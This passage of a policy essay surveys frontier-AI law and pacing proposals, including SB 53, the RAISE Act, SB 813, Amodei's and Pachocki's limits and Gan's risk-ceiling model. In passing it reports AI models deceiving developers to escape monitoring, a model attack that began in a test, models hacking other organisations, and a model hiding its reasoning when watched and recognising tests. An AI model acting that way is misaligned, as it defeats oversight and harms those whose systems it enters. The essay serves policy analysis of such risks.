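A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so his objection to singling out large models applies to it too. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The main difference from the vetoed bill is that SB 53 has no general duty of care. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, a working group Newsom convened after the veto had recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

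The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The harm from the flattering GPT-4o would not qualify, because it was spread across many separate conversations.

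A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The legislature mentions "due care" only in the introductory findings, which say that safety will depend partly on developers taking it. The operative sections don't require a developer to weigh risk against cost or to hold back a dangerous model, unless its own framework requires it to.

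The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, one five-thousandth of the $5 billion cost of delay in the worked example. Making a company keep its own promises has some value, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from replacing its promise to pause.

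The reporting duty also has gaps. It covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and injured nobody, so OpenAI could arguably have treated it as not reportable.

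### New York, Illinois and California's law on auditors

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The act barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or of at least $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the act did not specify how large a risk was unreasonable. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that this omission gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion.

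Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to change it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment replaced the original article with new sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's thresholds, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

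Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. California considered the same requirement for SB 53 but left it out of the final law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft put the start of audits at 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Audits make it harder for a company to misreport what it has done, but unless the auditor has a limit on risk to test against, an audit shows only whether the company followed its own rules.

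The first version of SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct, if an approved private body had certified their model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that immunity discourages care and leaves victims to absorb the loss. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. By May 2025 the bill had been amended so that a certificate would only have created a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

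GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the law, which lets the state designate expert auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit could help a court decide whether a developer took reasonable care, so the law is more closely linked to Hand's test than SB 53 is.

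| Law | Must the developer weigh risk against cost? | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | yes, through "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" | do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 (2025) | no | publish and follow a framework, report incidents |
| RAISE Act as first signed (2025) | yes, through "unreasonable risk" | do not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
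| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | no | publish safety protocols, report incidents |
| SB 813 (2026) | no, but an audit can count in a lawsuit | none for developers |

Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom ordered the state to seek expert advice on stronger measures. The measures listed in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) are auditors stationed inside AI companies, a "kill switch" that the government could verify, and wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of its AI. Two years earlier, SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability, outside audits and reports of models acting on their own.

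### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union asks developers of the most capable AI models to decide in advance what risk they will accept. A developer that signs the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must set criteria for acceptable risk, allow a safety margin, and continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risk meets those criteria. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. The developer writes its own criteria and could make them lenient, but loosening them quietly after a bad test result would be harder.

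The US federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced that the heads of leading technology companies had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so the government cannot fine a company for ignoring it.

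Such promises can still come to carry some weight in court. Hand left open whether a barge needed an attendant at night, and suggested that the custom of the harbour might settle it. If outside audits become customary among the largest AI companies, a developer without one will find it harder to persuade a court that it took reasonable care. But establishing this could take years of litigation, and a company could sign the accord and then hire a lenient auditor.

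### Benefits and costs of the rules

A legal duty can make a developer take into account the harm it could cause others. It also binds the developer's rivals, so a careful company has less reason to fear that a careless one will overtake it. Both benefits depend on the penalty being large enough to matter and on the law covering every serious competitor. A state law might not cover a Chinese developer that does no business in that state.

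Critics reply that rules protect the companies that can most easily afford them. A fixed compliance cost of $5 million a year is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but about 0.01 per cent for one that earns $40 billion. SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting smaller developers from most of its duties, but those developers have the least to lose in a lawsuit. California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to legislate again.

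Rules can also slow useful work. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will notice a disaster they allowed but not a cure they delayed. The software industry group BSA called even SB 813's voluntary framework premature. Different rules in each state add to the cost of compliance, and if states also interpret "unreasonable risk" differently, a national developer may have to meet the strictest interpretation.

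There is little evidence yet to settle the dispute. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic released new models and grew quickly throughout that year, so its duties to publish and report evidently did not slow them much. Their models also broke into other organisations' systems that year. No American state has yet enforced the duty of reasonable care that SB 1047 proposed, so neither its opponents' predictions of lost innovation nor its supporters' predictions of greater safety have been tested.

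## Proposals for an industry-wide risk ceiling or speed limit

None of these American laws limits how fast a developer may advance. In the second half of 2026, employees and leaders of AI companies called for limits that would slow all the leading developers together, and researchers began to calculate what such limits would achieve.

An industry-wide rule makes delay cheaper for each developer. In the worked example, a three-month delay costs the developer $5 billion, of which $3 billion may be sales lost to a competitor. If the competitor has to wait too, the developer loses only $2 billion, and its break-even point falls from 0.5 to 0.2 percentage points. The delay also removes more risk, because it keeps a rival's model with the same fault off the market.

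An industry-wide delay hurts the public more than a delay by one company, because customers have no rival to switch to. Companies would still consider only their own losses, so a limit they chose among themselves would probably be too lax.

AI developers may not be legally free to agree on a common limit. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, American courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, and existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A common limit therefore needs the government's support, or at least its permission.

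### The proposals of 2026

In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not set a limit.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study the problem directly. He thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek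 agreement with countries such as China. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should start setting standards voluntarily, since laws take time.

His November essay turned this into five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists. Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it could help build a more powerful successor. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

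The wait is a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Its effect depends on how often new models appear. At Anthropic's rate of about one every six weeks, a 60-day wait would keep capability researchers one or two generations behind the newest model, and a 90-day wait would keep them two or three behind. Anthropic's own 14-day wait slows research by about 3 per cent. If each additional generation behind slows research as much as the first, the longer waits would slow it by roughly 14 to 21 per cent.

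On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain capability until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a stated milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea and that Pachocki did not specify an initial limit or a date.

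One of Pachocki's measures is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for log perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely continuations. He expects new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about two continuations, but doesn't know what they would be.

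A company can calculate perplexity exactly, which makes it attractive as the basis for a rule. But laboratories use different data, so their scores are not comparable, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures, though none of them would directly measure how dangerous a model is.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, offers the most specific menu. The project is a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and its four options are:

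- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research
- a delay, such as nine months, before a company may use a new model in AI research
- a *risk ceiling*, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors

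### What a 1 per cent cap allows

A hazard rate of 1 per cent a month sounds strict until it is added up. Over 18 months, the time the AI Futures Project expects the most dangerous period to last at full speed, a company that stayed exactly at the cap would have a chance of causing a catastrophe of

$$1-e^{-0.01\times 18}\approx 16.5\%$$

Three companies at the cap would together create a risk of about 42 per cent. The total also grows if the companies slow down and so spend longer at the cap. One company at the cap for 30 months would create a risk of about 26 per cent. A monthly limit controls how fast risk builds up, so a regulator that cared about the total risk would need to limit that as well.

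Killing everyone would mean 8 billion deaths, so each company at the cap would cause an expected 80 million deaths a month, compared with about 5 million from all causes now. Over a year, the cap would also allow more than 1,000 times the risk that British regulators permit for a member of the public exposed to a hazard someone else creates. The argument for the cap is that uncapped development would be more dangerous. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development continues at full speed, and at about 40 per cent if assessors and a government cap limit each company's risk.

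### Gan's calculation

A regulator's promise to cap risk can conflict with a promise that slowing down will not hand the lead to a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University examines when a regulator can keep both promises. Gan models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work.

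Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, $S$, that makes every later model safer. The hazard rate is

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is capability, rising from 0 to 1, and $\dot F$ is the speed at which it rises. The term $h(F)$ is the risk that comes with time, from having a model of that capability in use. The term $k(F)\dot F$ is the risk that comes with each advance. Adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves the hazard.

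Gan's scenario comes from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the developer uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers, and reaches the final model in 18 months. The Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows each stage of development to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. The final model must therefore arrive within 30 months.

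Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from use of the final model alone would be 2.82 a month, or a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each. The unprotected hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to bring it down to that level.

Moving all computing power into safety research would multiply the safety share by 20, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so learning would go only 2.7 times as fast. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings would take at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. If safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, the same work would take more than 34 months, and no order of work or length of pause could keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57 per cent of the assumed productivity.

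By the same calculation, a ceiling of exactly 1 per cent per company would be harder to meet, requiring about 19 months of pure safety research and at least 64 per cent of the assumed productivity.

### Safety first, then development

These minimums leave no computing power for building the final model. Under Gan's proposed policy, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months, and capability does not advance. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, one year later.

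The second phase takes a smaller share of the developer's computing power because that power keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, so after a year the developer has four times as much. It can then reproduce its original capability research with 12.5 per cent of its computing power instead of 50. The other 87.5 per cent goes on safety research until the final model is ready in month 30.

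Both of the policy's promises hold if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. At the assumed productivity, the chance is 2 per cent.

Most of this safety comes from the knowledge gained, because the ceiling alone guarantees very little. A developer that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would face a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The policy does much better because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end.

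Under the policy, customers get no service for 30 months. They lose all the service value they would have had in the first two years, but only 13 per cent over five years, because growing computing power and better models put most of the value in the later years. A regulator sure of the assumed productivity could choose a milder version, with 7.5 months of pure safety research followed by some service to customers. That version would lose 4.1 per cent of five-year value and leave a risk of 8 per cent.

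Gan reports the lost services and the risk separately, but they can be compared using the break-even test. If the services would be worth $10 trillion over five years, losing 13 per cent of them is a loss of $1.3 trillion. With 8 billion lives at stake, the policy needs to lower the risk by less than 0.002 percentage points to break even, and in the scenario it lowers the risk by 67 points. Bostrom objects that people die while they wait for cures, but counting those deaths for the year's delay raises the reduction needed by at most about 0.8 points. The policy still passes easily on these inputs, so its value depends on whether they are anywhere near right.

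### The productivity of safety research

The 18 months, the 75 per cent, the 40 per cent and the one-year limit are all judgments from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan describes his numbers as implications of those judgments, not estimates.

The productivity figure is the least certain of them, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Gan works backwards from the Project's view that a cap on risk would cut the chance from 75 to 40 per cent. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have this effect, and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research must then remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. If the Project had guessed 60 per cent instead of 40, the 8.3 per cent figure would be much lower.

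The task would be easier under other people's lower estimates of the initial risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 per cent, with the same ceiling and productivity, the final model's unprotected hazard would be about four times the ceiling, and roughly six months of pure safety research would be enough. Gan also tests lower risks, but the required productivity stays the same because he lowers the ceiling in proportion.

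The scenario also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models protects much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the safety-first policy would need safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. Gan finds it best to pause at the very beginning if the knowledge lasts. If half of it faded but safety research became three times as productive along the way, a 12-month pause would best start in the tenth month, which is closer to Bostrom's advice to pause late. But at the scenario's ceiling, no 12-month pause of this kind would be enough, whenever it started.

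Another assumption in the model, that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the developer does, looks doubtful for a real company. A company that served no customers for 30 months would have no revenue to buy four times as many chips in the first year, and its investors might not wait. Without that growth, development would again take up half the computing power and leave much less for safety. Someone else, most likely a government, would have to pay for the chips.

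### Limiting risk or limiting activity

A risk ceiling sets the allowed hazard and lets the delay vary. If safety research is as productive as Gan's model assumes, the developer needs 12 months of delay to stay under the ceiling. At half that productivity it needs 25 months, and at a quarter it needs 52. A regulator that found safety research harder than expected would have to choose between enforcing the ceiling and keeping the lead.

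The AI Futures Project's other options fix what developers do with their computers. The dates are then predictable, and the risk varies with how well safety research goes. Gan tried several rules in ten versions of his model, each with different assumptions about how safety research works:

| Rule | What inspectors must check | Effect on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | the hazard itself | from 24 points higher to 74 points lower |
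| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | how the company uses its computing power | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Pause, with the freed computing power moved to safety | that capability research has stopped | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Delay before research can use new models | which models the researchers use | from 12 points higher to 36 points lower |

The two rules that move computing power into safety research early reduce the risk in every version. A slowdown that adds no safety knowledge can increase the risk, because the developer spends longer with dangerous models in use. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and the delay on research models would raise it by about 17.

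The last row is relevant to Amodei's proposal because a 60-to-90-day wait is the same type of rule. Gan's version delays research models by 21 months, so his figures greatly exaggerate the effect of Amodei's wait in either direction. But they suggest that lawmakers should pair the wait with a requirement to spend the time on safety.

The minimum shares also have to be set carefully. Gan's version leaves 7.7 per cent of computing power for capability research, which uses up exactly the year he allows. The Project's example of 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety leaves only 5 per cent, and by Gan's formula development would take about 33 months, three more than his limit.

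### Measuring the hazard and checking compliance

A ceiling requires an estimate of a model's monthly risk of catastrophe, and no record of events can settle that estimate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 per cent would take about 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe. Assessors would have to rely on tests and on reading a model's reasoning, and both are getting less reliable. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Two competent assessors could easily put the same model at 0.5 and 2 per cent a month, on opposite sides of a 1 per cent cap.

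The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would have the Department of Commerce license private organisations to judge whether the largest developers' safety plans keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X raises the concern, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, that too few organisations would qualify and that the shortage would work like a ban. Under the bill, government auditors would check for this every year. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants a government agency to review the models itself.

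Rules about computing power don't require anyone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, but inspectors would still have to see inside the company. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and experts can tell whether they are being used for training or for serving customers. Safety research is harder to tell from capability research, since a method that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic itself decides which research is which for its 14-day wait. A company required to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety would have a reason to count capability research toward that share.

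Amodei proposes embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports them but doubts that the risk reports would have much force, because any company could write one to satisfy the rules. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

### Whether China would overtake

Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China take the lead, and wants tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against the theft of models. His concern depends on Chinese developers keeping their present speed while American ones slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers would slow too, because they would have less American work to draw on. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if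 they could not train on American models' answers, copy methods that American companies have already proved, or steal secrets.

On this estimate, limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer tests before release would shrink it even less, because Chinese developers would also have to wait longer for new models to learn from. The AI Futures Project's figures are consistent with this: it puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that a rival would need about a year to close it if the leader stopped. None of these estimates has been tested in practice, and they apply only to delays of about a year, so they don't support the delay of 25 or 52 months that Gan's ceiling would require if safety research turned out to be weak.

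Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the September proposal, but neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed it. Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes China's state-run *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

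### Regulators' power and postponed benefits

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan tries to make AI trustworthy but not the officials who control it. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Fist, Khan and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, share some of this concern. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the dangers of bad regulation. They would first prepare for it by giving the government a clearer view of automated research and developing technology that lets distrustful parties check on each other.

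The FRONTIER Act partly answers the point about newcomers, since its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of recent spending on AI development. A 60-day wait also leaves officials less discretion than a risk ceiling, because they only have to check a date. An official who decides whether a model's hazard is 0.9 or 1.1 per cent has great power, and there is little evidence by which to judge the decision.

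Others object that a slowdown would postpone the benefits of AI. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's models, which companies and scientists have barely begun to exploit. Kokotajlo's group takes the same view in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a temporary pause by the United States and China. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that the plan still allows for unprecedented economic growth. The reply works well for rules that take computing power from capability research, such as those reserving a minimum share of it for customers, but not for Gan's safety-first policy, which would switch off today's models.

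### Stopping instead of slowing

Some critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes careful developers can build it safely.

In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause in training new frontier models, which Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes as lasting about ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train such models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that governments could enforce this, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines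 and depends on a single German firm for their mirrors. They say anyone trying to cheat would need hundreds of thousands of older chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that they were doing something else.

Such a stop would give safety research time to succeed even if progress were slow. By Gan's figures, holding capability at its starting level for ten years would carry only about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from the models still in use, if researchers kept learning at half the usual rate. But ten years is far longer than any country's lead, so the stop would require both the United States and China to take part, while a one-year delay might not.

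A US law could come sooner than a treaty. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation, but the obstacle is Trump's opposition. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives after the November elections. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a pacing law would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted for it. Wiblin expects more support for narrower measures, including a requirement that companies stop China from stealing their models before they train more powerful ones. Anthropic gave much the same reason for delaying its own training run, and such a law would make its rivals delay too.
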